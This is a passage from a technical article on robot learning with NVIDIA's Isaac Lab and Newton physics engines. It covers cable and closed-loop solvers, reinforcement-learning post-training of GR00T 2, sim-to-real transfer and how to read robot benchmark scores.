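Here *y*ᵢ is where the point would go without the springs. The formula is a weighted average of *y*ᵢ and the positions set by the two neighbours. With a mass of 1 gram, a step of 0.01 seconds and a stiffness of 45 newtons per metre, the weight on *y*ᵢ, *m*/*h*², is 10 and the combined weight on the neighbours' positions, 2*k*, is 90. If *y*ᵢ is 1 millimetre from the average of the neighbours' positions, the point ends up 0.1 millimetres from that average.

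The solver can't overshoot in the way described above, however stiff the spring. It can also update many points at once, because points that aren't neighbours don't appear in each other's formulas. But each pass carries a change only a point or two along the cable, so a tug on the plug takes many passes to reach the far end. If the solver stops too soon, the cable stretches more than it should.

A real cable moves in three dimensions and resists bending and twisting. Newton 1.5.0 added experimental ways to set stretch, shear, bend and twist independently, according to Humanoid.guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation*. That suits an Ethernet cable, which is stiff in some of these ways and floppy in others. VBD also handles cloth and soft solids such as rubber parts.

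Another reason robotic hands are difficult to simulate is that some have linkages that form a closed loop, such as a rod that bends two finger joints together. Most engines describe a robot by its joint angles, so a hand with 20 simple hinges needs 20 numbers. Its parts can't separate, because joint angles can't describe a gap between them. This works well when the joints branch like a tree, from the wrist to the fingertips. In a closed loop, the angles are no longer independent, and the engine needs extra equations to keep the loop closed.

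Disney Research developed the Kamino solver for mechanisms like these, according to the Newton project's release announcement. Kamino gives each part its own position and orientation, so the 20 moving parts of this hand need 120 numbers. It then adds five constraints for each hinge, 100 in all, which leaves the same 20 possible movements. Kamino treats a loop as another constraint. However, small errors can pull the joints apart, so Kamino makes a correction at every step in proportion to the gap. The developer has to choose the strength of this correction, because the joints drift if it is too weak and shake if it is too strong.

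Plugging in a cable involves a rigid arm and a flexible cable, and no single solver is best at both. Isaac Lab can couple two solvers, with MuJoCo-Warp simulating the arm and VBD simulating the cable. The contact forces must be consistent between the two solvers, because the gripper and cable push on each other. If the solvers exchange contact data too rarely, the cable reacts to an outdated finger position, and a firm grip can start to vibrate.

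In June, these solvers were at very different stages in Isaac Lab, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Features*, a guide to what worked with Newton:

| Solver | Main use | Status in June 2026 | Tasks it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo-Warp | Rigid robots and objects | Main tested solver, in a beta integration | Walking, reaching, turning a cube in a robotic hand |
| VBD | Cables, cloth, soft solids | Experimental | Lifting cloth and a soft object, coupled with MuJoCo-Warp |
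| Kamino | Mechanisms with closed loops | Beta | A pole balanced on a cart, a four-legged toy robot |

Although its developers built Kamino for complex mechanisms, NVIDIA had tested it in Isaac Lab only on two very simple robots, and the hands in the list used MuJoCo-Warp. Development continued for months afterwards, and in November Docca wrote that Isaac Lab can now model cables, cloth and hands with many interacting joints because it is more closely integrated with Newton. MicroAGI's work on Ethernet cables suggests that the tools were by then good enough for a real project. But a developer who wants to use VBD or Kamino should still check its current status.

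### What still needs PhysX

PhysX was the default engine in June, and Isaac Lab's developers measure the others against it. Its main advantage is coverage. NVIDIA's *Supported Features* for PhysX says it works with every public asset, sensor and renderer in the framework, and that most of the included tasks use it by default.

Several features worked only with PhysX at that time. One was the surface gripper, a simulated suction cup that matters for warehouse robots that pick up boxes. In *Unable to use Surface gripper extension with Newton in IsaacSim 6.0*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reported that the gripper didn't respond and was told that Newton didn't support it, but that NVIDIA would consider it for Isaac Sim 6.1. Newton also didn't support training several robots with separate policies in one scene.

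Developers often randomly vary surface friction during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value. NVIDIA's migration guide includes this step in its sample settings for PhysX but not for Newton. This is another gap, and it affects almost everyone who wants to use a policy on a physical robot.

Deformable objects were on this list in the first beta, but the second beta added experimental versions for Newton. Some of the other gaps may have closed by the final release. Unlike PhysX, Newton is differentiable, which means it can calculate how a small change in a push or in the friction would alter the result. A developer can use this to adjust the simulated cable until it bends like a real one, without guessing at values.

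A laboratory with a working PhysX project and suction grippers had little reason to switch to Newton in June. Newton made more sense for new projects with cables or cloth, or for training on machines without Isaac Sim.

### Where the 2.5-fold speed gain comes from

Speed is the other reason to switch. Docca reports that in a benchmark of dexterous manipulation with camera images, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton completed and learned from up to 2.5 times as many simulated steps per second as Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX.

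This compares two complete systems. The engine and the framework, with its new data handling, both changed, and the renderer may have changed too. Docca's sentence omits the GPU, the number of environments and the image size, all of which affect the result. "Up to" means that 2.5 is the best result, so a typical gain is probably smaller.

A little arithmetic limits how much of the gain can come from the engine. If physics takes up a share *p* of the original time and the new engine is *s* times as fast, the whole system becomes faster by a factor of:

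1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Even an infinitely fast engine could speed up training by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of time spent on physics. For the engine alone to produce a 2.5-fold speedup, physics must have taken at least 60% of the time. That is possible for a hand with many contacts, but in a task with cameras, rendering the images and training the network on them also take a lot of time. If physics took 40%, the engine could contribute a factor of at most 1.7, and the rest of the speedup would have to come from other changes.

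NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation*, a 2025 post about Newton's beta, comes closer to comparing the engines. It reports that MuJoCo-Warp was up to 65% faster than PhysX at manipulating an object in a robotic hand. If the same advantage held in the newer benchmark, the other changes would account for a further factor of about 1.5 (1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 2.5). But the tasks may differ, and Newton has had more than a year of improvements, so the engine's share could now be larger. The Isaac Lab timings in NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* don't help settle this, because they all used PhysX.

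Version 3.0 can load either engine, which makes the missing test easy. NVIDIA could run the benchmark on 2.3 with PhysX, on 3.0 with PhysX and on 3.0 with Newton, using the same GPU, the same image size and, as far as possible, the same renderer. Comparing the two PhysX runs would show the effect of the framework, and comparing the two 3.0 runs would show the effect of the engine. A laboratory that already uses PhysX would want to know this before spending weeks retuning friction, because it might get much of the gain by just updating Isaac Lab.

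NVIDIA's comparisons with MuJoCo give far larger numbers. They set MuJoCo-Warp against MJX, an earlier version of MuJoCo that also runs on GPUs. The later results come from NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, published in March 2026:

| When | GPU | Speed relative to MJX, locomotion | Speed relative to MJX, manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
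| 2025 beta | GeForce RTX 4090 | up to 152 times | up to 313 times |
| March 2026 | RTX PRO 6000 | 252 times | 475 times |

The ratio's rise from 152 to 252 reflects better software or a different test, not the newer GPU. NVIDIA wrote in the 2025 post that that GPU sped up MuJoCo-Warp by up to 44% but MJX by up to 75%. If those figures apply to the locomotion test, the change of GPU alone would have reduced the ratio to about 125.

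These ratios don't measure how Isaac Lab compares with PhysX or with MuJoCo on a CPU, and none of these figures compares complete training runs in Isaac Lab with those in another open simulator. MJX performs poorly in scenes with many contacts, which probably explains why the ratio is so much higher for manipulation. NVIDIA describes Isaac Lab and MuJoCo as complementary, with MuJoCo convenient for quick prototypes and Isaac Lab better suited to complex scenes, thousands of parallel copies and realistic sensors.

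Higher throughput also doesn't guarantee that a robot learns its task sooner. Suppose physics takes half of each training step, and the plug slips through the socket wall unless the developer doubles the number of physics steps. Each training step then takes 1.5 times as long, and a 2.5-fold gain in throughput shrinks to about 1.7. For delicate work, a more useful measure would be the hours of training until the policy succeeds in, say, 90% of attempts, with both engines tuned for the task.

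## Practice in simulation and transfer to the real robot

After five demonstrations, GR00T 2 averages a 95% success rate on short tasks. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts a day fails 50 times a day. More demonstrations would probably reduce that number, but imitation has a weakness on precise tasks such as inserting a plug into a socket. Its loss measures how closely the policy copies the operator, not whether the plug goes in. A one-millimetre error adds the same amount to the loss in open air, where it does no harm, as at the rim of the socket, where it can jam the plug.

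A policy can also learn the wrong cue for a correct movement. Operators pause to line up the plug and then push, so the policy may learn to push after a pause, whether or not the plug is straight. Kyle Vedder's November 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes this kind of "causal confusion" in early chatbots, which treated their own wrong answers as evidence for later ones.

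In *GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project on training humanoids in simulation, a controller that only followed reference body movements copied them more closely than any other version tested, but it handled the object successfully in only 39.7% of simulated attempts. The researchers then added a small network that received information about the object and was trained with reinforcement learning. Success rose to 81.4%, although the body followed the reference slightly less closely. The new network also opened and closed the hands, so practice doesn't explain the whole gain. The test was also lenient, since an attempt counted as successful if the object stayed within 20 centimetres of its planned position on average.

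Developers can use a method called DAgger to correct such errors without reinforcement learning. The policy attempts the task, a person supplies better movements where it goes wrong, and the developers train it on those corrections. Vedder writes that robotics laboratories now build their post-training on this method, but he considers it untenable for people to supply corrections for every new task.

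### One round of practice

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a reward instead of a person's corrections. *RL Post-Training for VLA Models*, an Isaac Lab guide for developers, describes collecting demonstrations, training a model such as GR00T on them, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. For this last stage to work, the model must already succeed some of the time.

In the cable task, a round begins with simulated attempts, each ending when the plug seats or time runs out. The software records every action chunk and how likely the policy was to produce it.

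A second network, the *critic*, estimates the chance of success at each moment. The *advantage* of a movement is how far the outcome exceeds that estimate. If the plug is well aligned and the critic's estimate is 90%, seating it has an advantage of only 0.1. If the plug has caught on the rim and the estimate is 20%, a wiggle that frees and seats it has an advantage of 0.8. Training therefore most strongly reinforces the recoveries that were missing from the demonstrations.

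The usual way to update the weights is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). It compares the new policy's probability of making a recorded movement with the old policy's:

*ρ* = π_new(*a* | *o*) / π_old(*a* | *o*)

PPO then adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

where *A* is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. Xie and colleagues used *ε* = 0.2. If the old policy made the wiggle 5% of the time, the update gains nothing by raising that above 6%. The simulator then runs new attempts with the updated policy, and the old ones are of little further use. This constant need for fresh attempts is why, as Mittal and colleagues explain, simulators that run many scenes in parallel suit this kind of learning.

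Clipping limits each round but not the total change. Ten rounds of 20% growth would take the wiggle from 5% to 31%, and a model that practises only with cables could gradually lose its ability to fold a shirt. One protection is to subtract a penalty for differing from the original policy, π₀:

average reward − *β* × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and developers choose *β*. Another protection is to freeze most of the weights. Xie and colleagues left their pretrained controller unchanged and trained only the small added network. They scaled its corrections down to a tenth and penalised large ones. With either protection, developers would need to rerun the old tasks after training to check whether it worked.

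### Why a diffusion policy is harder to update

PPO needs the probability of each movement, which a simple policy provides directly. If the policy outputs an average wrist turn *μ* and a spread *σ*, the log-probability of turning the wrist by *a* is −(*a* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) plus a term that doesn't depend on *a*.

GR00T 2 instead reaches its movements by removing noise. In the earlier wrist example, the model outputs the final 2 degrees, but not how likely that result was across all possible starting points. For a model that follows its estimate *û* smoothly from noise *ε*ₐ to movement *a*, the exact answer is

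log *p*(*a*) = log *p*(*ε*ₐ) − ∫₀¹ ∇·*û*(*a*ₜ, *t*) d*t*

The term ∇·*û* measures how much the estimate spreads nearby values apart. Calculating it for every number in every chunk at every update takes a great deal of compute when the network is large.

One solution is to add a little fresh noise at each step. RLinf's *RL on GR00T-N1.5 Models*, part of the manual for an open-source training tool, uses this approach with four denoising steps. Suppose the wrist value is at −1 and the model's estimate would take it to −0.25, but the added noise takes it to −0.2. The formula above gives the probability of that step, with −0.25 as the average. PPO can then use the sum of the log-probabilities of all four steps. The noise also makes the policy try slightly different movements, which it needs to do to find better ones.

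RLinf also turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights could give two different probabilities for the same movement, and PPO would count the difference as a change in the policy.

GR00T 2 adds a further difficulty because it is a world action model. It removes noise from the predicted video and the movements at the same time, and the movements depend on the video. Developers have to include the video in the probability calculation or find a way to hold it fixed. RLinf's release notes list reinforcement learning for GR00T N1.6 and N1.7, but only supervised training for DreamZero, the closest documented relative of GR00T 2.

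Isaac Lab 3.0 adds a library for this stage, Isaac RL Post Training (RLPT). NVIDIA's product page doesn't name the library's algorithm or explain how it handles predicted video. MicroAGI's project indicates that reinforcement learning on GR00T 2 is possible, though Docca doesn't say whether the company used RLPT.

### MicroAGI's Ethernet cables

Swapping a cable is harder than plugging one in because the YAM arm first has to press the plastic latch on the old plug while pulling it out. It then lines up the new plug and pushes until it clicks. MicroAGI uses AI agents to build and calibrate a simulation of this scene, and GR00T 2 practises there before working with real cables.

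To build the scene, an agent needs models of the arm, the cable and the sockets, a test for success and a way to reset everything. Calibration then adjusts the simulation until it behaves like the real equipment. Docca doesn't describe MicroAGI's procedure, but the cable's stiffness makes a good example. If a length *L* of cable sticks out from a clamp, its end droops by approximately

*δ* = *qL*⁴ / 8*B*

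where *q* is the weight per unit of length and *B* is the bending stiffness. Suppose 20 centimetres of the real cable droops by 8 millimetres and the simulated one by 10. The simulated cable is too floppy, and the agent should raise *B* by 25%. An agent can repeat this sort of test and adjustment many times without getting bored.

The socket is more difficult because high friction and a tight fit both make a plug hard to push in. An agent that matches only the pushing force could mistake one for the other. The simulation would then reproduce the calibration test but behave differently from the real socket when the plug arrived at an angle. Testing several angles and speeds would help separate the two causes.

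Docca gives no success rates for the cable swap, before or after reinforcement learning, in simulation or on the arm. These rates would show how much practice improved success on the arm and how large a sim-to-real gap remained. For example, if success rose from 50% to 95% in simulation and from 45% to 70% on the arm, both figures would be 25 points. A video of one successful swap is consistent with that result, but also with much better or worse ones.

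### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the gap as a mismatch between two functions. From the same state *x* and command *u*, the simulator and the real world produce different next states:

*x*′_sim = *f*_sim(*x*, *u*, *e*)

*x*′_real = *f*_real(*x*, *u*)

Here *e* stands for the simulator's settings, such as masses. The difference matters most when it changes an outcome, as it can when a plug meets a socket. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay on industrial robots, also identifies contact as the point where policies trained in simulation fail.

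| Source of the gap | What can go wrong with the cable | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The simulated rim is too soft, so a crooked plug slides in | Finer physics steps, measured shapes and stiffness |
| Friction | The real plug slips in the gripper | Calibration, then random variation |
| Delay | The arm reacts to a position the plug has already left | Simulated delays and realistic motor models |
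| Appearance | Glare on the real socket hides its edge | Varied lighting and textures, more realistic images |

Calibration can't remove every error, so developers also vary settings such as friction at random, a method called *domain randomisation*. If the best estimate of a friction coefficient is 0.4, the simulator might draw a value between 0.3 and 0.5 for each attempt. The real value may fall outside the range if it is too narrow, but training on too wide a range may produce a slow, cautious policy that works throughout the range but never very well.

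The policy can also learn to estimate the settings as it works. Stanford's lecture slides *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (2026) describe training a teacher policy with information available only in simulation, such as the exact friction. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using its own recent sensor readings. If those readings show more drag on the plug than expected, the student can push harder without being given the friction coefficient.

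To make simulations look more realistic, NVIDIA offers a version of Cosmos 3 that turns simulated depth images into photorealistic video, and a renderer for scenes that developers have reconstructed from real places. These tools don't make simulated forces more accurate, such as the force needed to push a plug into a socket.

Some errors appear only on the real robot. *TRANSIC*, a paper on transferring policies from simulation, describes a method that trains the robot on corrections people make as it works. In its examples, one robot hovered without reaching a light bulb, and another pressed its gripper so low against a table that the gripper bent. This kind of real-world fine-tuning requires some of the human labour that simulation saves, but people have to correct only what the simulator got wrong.

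### GRAIL

GRAIL, by Xie and colleagues, generates the movement a humanoid starts from when it practises a task such as picking up a box. People normally supply that movement through teleoperation or motion capture. The paper is one of two from NVIDIA among the six finalists for CoRL's best paper awards.

The researchers start with a 3D scene containing an object and a human figure with the proportions of a Unitree G1 robot. They render one image of the scene, and Kling, a commercial video model, uses it to generate a clip of the figure handling the object. Software then reconstructs the movement in 3D, which is much easier than with ordinary video because the researchers already know the camera's position, the object's shape and the size of everything in the scene. A simulated body could closely follow the resulting movements in 88.9% of frames, compared with 24.0% for the best competing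 method.

Each five-second clip takes about 14 minutes to process on one A100 chip. At that rate, processing the project's 20,000-plus sequences would take roughly 4,700 chip-hours, plus the time spent on clips that the software discarded.

The sequences show roughly how a robot should move, but not which motor commands will keep it upright with a box in its hands. Xie and colleagues trained policies to choose those commands with PPO in Isaac Lab, using 64 chips with 1,024 simulated robots on each. Each robot made 24 decisions per round for 30,000 rounds, a total of about 47 billion decisions in roughly 30 hours. A single physical robot making 50 decisions a second would need 30 years to make that many.

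In the last stage, new policies learned to work from a head camera, using randomised images, and then controlled a physical G1. The robot climbed stairs with 90% success. It picked up five kinds of object from its training with 84% success and five new ones with 80%. With ten attempts per object, that is 42 and 40 successes out of 50, so the four-point drop could easily be luck. Success also varied widely between objects. The robot picked up the cube in all ten attempts, the apple in six and a lint roller in five.

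These are good results for a robot trained for these tasks without teleoperation. They are weaker evidence for work like MicroAGI's, because GRAIL's hands had only two commands, open and close, and a robot can pick up a tea box despite errors that would jam a plug.

### Vedder's argument

Vedder thinks most robot learning will follow this recipe. Developers first trained language models to imitate enormous amounts of text, then to imitate better examples, and he writes that they now spend most of their training compute on reinforcement learning. He expects robot learning to develop the same way because imitation also makes robot models capable but unreliable. He thinks the remaining task is to make reinforcement learning work for robots, and he has "a high degree of confidence" in what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Developers would model a real scene in an ordinary physics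 simulator, let the policy practise there and return it to the real robot.

MicroAGI's project closely fits that description, and other developers also use imitation learning first and reinforcement learning second. Isaac for Healthcare, NVIDIA's set of tools for medical robots, trains GR00T on demonstrations and then uses PPO for precise work such as assembling a trocar, a surgical instrument. NVIDIA's COMPASS follows the same order for robots that navigate buildings, without using data from physical robots. According to The Robot Report, the Chinese company AGIBOT has added RLinf to its own simulator to make its models more precise. These projects show that developers find the approach promising, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

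The comparison between training robots and training language models is weakest when it comes to the simulator. The tests that score a language model's code during practice can be the same ones a programmer would run, but a simulated socket only approximates a real one. In the Imbue podcast *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* (2023), Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, discussed why simulation is "doomed to succeed". This old joke among roboticists means that a method will always work in a simulator that leaves out whatever would have made it fail.

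Practice on real robots avoids this problem. Training from scratch on real robots is infeasible if it takes 47 billion decisions, but a pretrained model may need far fewer. If an attempt and a reset together take a minute, ten arms working 20 hours a day can make 12,000 attempts a day. That might be enough for a policy that already succeeds half the time, if a machine can do the resets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* reports on a task about as delicate as MicroAGI's, and this is evidence against Vedder's view to the extent that the robots practised on physical boards.

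Simulation also loses some of its advantage when the policy is large. Isaac Lab's trocar example runs four simulated scenes at once by default, rather than thousands, because the model and the camera images take up so much memory. A laboratory with four real arms could run as many trials at once, though developers with more chips can raise the number of simulated scenes.

Learned video models are the other alternative to a traditional simulator. They can learn how a cable looks and bends from recordings, so nobody has to model it by hand, but for now they are slow. On a GB300 chip, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 simulator for two-armed robots produces only about 1.6 seconds of ordinary video per second. GRAIL's robots trained in a physics engine, where each L40, an older chip, handled about 6,800 decisions a second. At 50 decisions per second of robot time, that is more than two minutes of practice every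 second. The physics engine had less to compute, though, because GRAIL's robots did not need camera images at that stage.

The accuracy of video models may be a bigger obstacle than their speed. Reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, even if it works only because of a mistake in the model. If a video model sometimes shows a crooked plug sliding into its socket, the policy will learn to push plugs in crooked. A physics engine also has errors, but a developer can correct its friction coefficient, while a video model has no such number to adjust.

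GRAIL suggests that video models and physics engines can be used together, with the video model generating movements and the physics engine filtering out those that a robot can't carry out. Vedder's case for traditional simulators is therefore strongest for walking, lifting and other skills that need a great deal of practice but tolerate small errors. For pushing a plug the last millimetre into a socket, a few thousand real attempts might be cheaper than building a simulator accurate enough to replace them.

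## Robot benchmarks and what their scores show

NVIDIA designed and ran the tests behind GR00T 2's 65% and 95% success rates, so those figures don't show how the model compares with its competitors. A *benchmark* is a shared test that many developers use, and a *leaderboard* ranks their results. Docca writes that GR00T 2 was among the top three VLAs and world action models on four benchmarks in early November: RoboLab, RoboDojo, RoboCasa365 and MolmoSpaces. The announcement mentions "multiple leaderboard wins" but gives no scores or exact ranks. For two of the four benchmarks, competitors' results set rough limits on GR00T 2's possible scores.

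### What a benchmark fixes and what it leaves open

A benchmark for the cable task would standardize the robot, the cable, the socket positions, the number of attempts and the test for success. That test needs some thought because a plug resting on the rim can briefly look seated. Truman Hickok's *SO-101 Bench*, a simulated benchmark for a cheap robot arm, counts an attempt as successful only if the result holds for five seconds.

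Organisers usually let entrants choose their own training data, and the amounts vary widely. RoboDojo comes with a standard set of demonstrations, and *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首* (高, 2026) reports that Chen's Video Prediction Policy 2 (VPP2) used no other data for its entry. By contrast, Motubrain 2.0, a WAM from the Chinese company 生数科技 (Shengshu), was trained on 2.5 million hours of video and robot data, according to 雷峰网's *直播 25 天训出一个模型，五项登顶，一群 00 后的 Physical AI 实验*.

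The number of steps a robot may take also affects its score. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra studied RoboDojo's demonstrations and was then allowed ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because the model could notice a failed action and try again.

Simulated tests of AI agents commonly pause the simulator while the model computes, and Hickok acknowledges that his own test does too. In such a test, a model that needs ten seconds per decision is at no disadvantage to one that needs 124 milliseconds, whereas on a real conveyor belt the part would be gone before the slower model decided.

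A high score can also come from a shortcut. Hickok cites a policy with only 0.54 million parameters that scores 95.1% on LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks on which Yu and colleagues' policy reached 97.8%. In another experiment he cites, researchers replaced the written instructions with a code for each task and nearly matched the best published results. A policy can evidently do well on LIBERO by recognising which memorised task it faces. Some policies that score above 90% on LIBERO fall below 30% when researchers make modest changes to the scenes.

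### RoboLab

RoboLab has 120 simulated tasks, which NVIDIA classes as simple (64), moderate (39) or complex (17). Most entries are based on ten attempts per task, or 1,200 in all. The leaderboard lists each model's success rate, a score with partial credit, and the speed and smoothness of the robot's movements. NVIDIA points out that success rate alone doesn't distinguish a smooth, direct attempt from a slow, jerky one. Partial credit can also raise a model's score well above its success rate. DreamZero completed 14.1% of its attempts at complex tasks but scored 35.9. If a completed attempt is worth 100 points, its failed attempts earned about 25 points each on average.

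These are some of the entries:

| Rank | Model | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agent built on a language model | 86.0% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2% |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 42.9% |
| 12 | DreamZero | WAM | 25.7% |
| 15 | GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% |

GR00T 2 isn't on this undated leaderboard, and NVIDIA has paused submissions. To rank third among the VLAs and WAMs listed, it would have to beat FLUX 3 Action's 42.9% success rate, which is about six times that of GR00T N1.6. That would still place it only sixth overall. The threshold may have been lower on 9 November if some of these models entered later.

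Limiting the claim to VLAs and WAMs therefore makes a large difference, because it excludes AMP1, whose success rate is 37 points above that of the best VLA, and systems that combine a WAM with a separate vision-language model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models also held the top two places on 23 November in an index that pools several robot benchmarks. Nine of the ten highest-ranked models in that index were less than three months old, so a top-three ranking can go out of date within weeks.

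Small differences in rank mean little. With 1,200 attempts, chance alone gives a success rate near 43% a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points either way. NVIDIA lists FLUX 3 Action as tied with a system at 42.3%.

NVIDIA also helps test its own models against those of its competitors. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, NVIDIA staff run the RoboLab experiments. At CoRL, the company introduced more open benchmarks built with partners. There is no sign that this has skewed RoboLab in NVIDIA's favour, since GR00T N1.6 is 19th of the 21 entries. But an outside laboratory should be able to check GR00T 2's result once NVIDIA releases the weights.

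### RoboDojo

The simulated part of RoboDojo has 42 tasks, with 50 attempts at each (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). The tasks are in five categories: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and "open" tasks. According to the benchmark's own paper, *RoboDojo* (2026), the eight open tasks require skills from the training data, but in a way that is new to the policy. The overall result is the simple average of the five categories. As in RoboLab, it is reported as both a success rate and a Score that gives partial credit.

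Specialised robot models have done very badly on the open tasks. On 10 September, none of the nine best scored above 5 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra scored 34. Leaving out the open tasks can therefore change a ranking. 雷峰网 reports that Motubrain 2.0 came first with an average Score of 49.95 across the other four categories, and averaged 41.28 across all five. If both are unweighted averages, its Score on the open tasks was about 6.6 (5 × 41.28 − 4 × 49.95).

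The best specialised models improved quickly over the autumn. 高 reported VPP2's result in October. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) gives the December figure, for a WAM from the company Manifold AI.

| Date of leaderboard or report | Model | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | DM0.5 | 19.34% | 24.90 |
| 9 October | VPP2 | 32.26% | 39.26 |
| 26 November | Motubrain 2.0 | – | 41.28 |
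| 1 December | WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview | 36.05% | – |

The last two rows come from reports published within a week of each other, and either model could be ranked first. Their figures aren't comparable, though, because a model's Score is normally higher than its success rate; VPP2's two results, for example, differ by seven points.

Based on the same results, GR00T 2's success rate was probably between 15% and 36%. By 9 October three specialised models had success rates of 32.3%, 19.3% and 14.9%, so GR00T 2 needed more than 14.9% to reach the top three in November, unless one of them left the leaderboard. On 1 December WorldScape led the simulated leaderboard with 36.05%, ahead of NVIDIA.

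That is far below its 95% average after five demonstrations. RoboDojo requires two arms, and many of its tasks are longer or more intricate than the brief ones in NVIDIA's own test, so the 95% is not a measure of general skill.

The estimate assumes that NVIDIA's claim refers to the simulated leaderboard, though Docca doesn't specify which leaderboard is meant. RoboDojo also has a physical part, in which Yu and colleagues tested their model on 18 tasks with three kinds of two-armed robot. The benchmark's organisers provide the robots and set the rules for these tests, so entrants can't choose a laboratory that favours their model.

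### RoboCasa365 and MolmoSpaces

RoboCasa365 is a large simulation of household tasks for training and testing general-purpose robots. The organisers rerun entries themselves, which makes it harder for a developer to submit only its luckiest run. For one entry, described in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), they posted their own results for each task on 28 September and accepted the entry two days later.

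MolmoSpaces is an open-source platform that works with several simulators and training methods. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes it as technically a leaderboard for mobile robots, although most current interest is in handling objects.

GR00T 2's top-three rank on these two benchmarks is hard to interpret without a score. Third place could mean that the model completes most of the tasks, or that every VLA and WAM fails most of them.

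### Does a simulated score predict a real one?

Hickok built SO-101 Bench partly to answer this question. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok scanned a real one and its surroundings, then built a matching simulation, or *digital twin*, in Isaac Lab. The robot has to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction. Hickok scores these as five families of tasks, each with three groups of objects (ones from the training data, new examples of familiar kinds, and new kinds), for 15 combinations.

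He trained one GR00T N1.6 policy only on recordings from the real arm and another only on simulated recordings, then compared them on all 15 combinations. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.86, and the policies failed in similar ways. The simulated success rates therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in the real ones (0.86² ≈ 0.74). This is good evidence that the same combinations are difficult in the twin and on the real arm. But each policy ran in the setting it had trained for, so the comparison doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

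In a separate experiment, Hickok ran five systems that had never trained on data from the real setup, using the same weights on the simulated and physical arms. The systems ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the simulator overestimated every success rate, by 9 to 31 points. The gap between two models can therefore differ by up to 22 points from simulation to the real robot, so a lead of four or five points on a simulated leaderboard is too small to rely on.

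The gap between simulated and real success rates depends on the robot and simulator, so subtracting a standard 9 to 31 points from GR00T 2's leaderboard scores would not reliably correct them. Hickok cites a study of five policies and 1,115 physical attempts in which SIMPLER, another simulated benchmark, ranked the policies quite differently from tests on the real robot. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, where laboratories test policies on physical robots. That supports using RoboLab to compare models, but a model that succeeds 43% of the time in simulation won't necessarily do so on a physical robot.

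SO-101 Bench would also be a useful test for GR00T 2, because every learned policy gets the same task-specific training. Hickok fine-tuned each one on the same 3,629 simulated demonstrations for 36 hours on four A100 chips. The two best scored about 61%, and none exceeded 17% when the robot had to rotate an object to fit it into a tight space. A high score for GR00T 2 under these conditions would suggest that its pretraining had given it better general skills. It would show little about how well the model handles cables, since all the simulated objects are rigid.

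### Automated tests on physical robots

Testing on a physical robot avoids the problem of simulation, but people normally have to reset the scene and judge each attempt. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) automates both jobs. It is also an NVIDIA project, presented at the same conference as GR00T 2.

A vision-language model generates a task based on the objects in front of the robot, such as putting a marker in a cup, along with yes-or-no questions about whether the robot grasped the marker, lifted it, and got it into the cup. After the robot's attempt, a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, answers the questions from the video, and the share of yes answers becomes the progress score. The next task starts from whatever state the scene is in, so nobody has to reset the objects. Each robot station completes 23.0 attempts an hour, compared with 14.8 when run by hand, and 100 attempts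 take about 5 minutes of human work instead of 4 hours.

Since no two policies face exactly the same tasks, the software pairs attempts that are similar in difficulty, objects and skills. If policies *i* and *j* make progress of *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ, policy *i* receives this share of the win:

*y* = *P*ᵢ / (*P*ᵢ + *P*ⱼ)

Progress of 60% against 20% gives a share of 0.75. The software then looks for ratings *R* that best reproduce all the shares, using the same scale as chess ratings:

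*y* ≈ 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400))

A steady share of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. Sandhu and colleagues tested five policies this way, with 350 attempts each, and compared the results with a conventional test of up to 40 attempts per policy that people reset and graded:

| Policy | Rating | Success, automated | Success, conventional | Progress, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
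| DreamZero | 1580 | 13.1% | 31.6% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 | 1539 | 7.7% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1500 | 3.4% | 10.0% | 43.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 1456 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 1453 | 0.6% | 12.5% | 34.3% |

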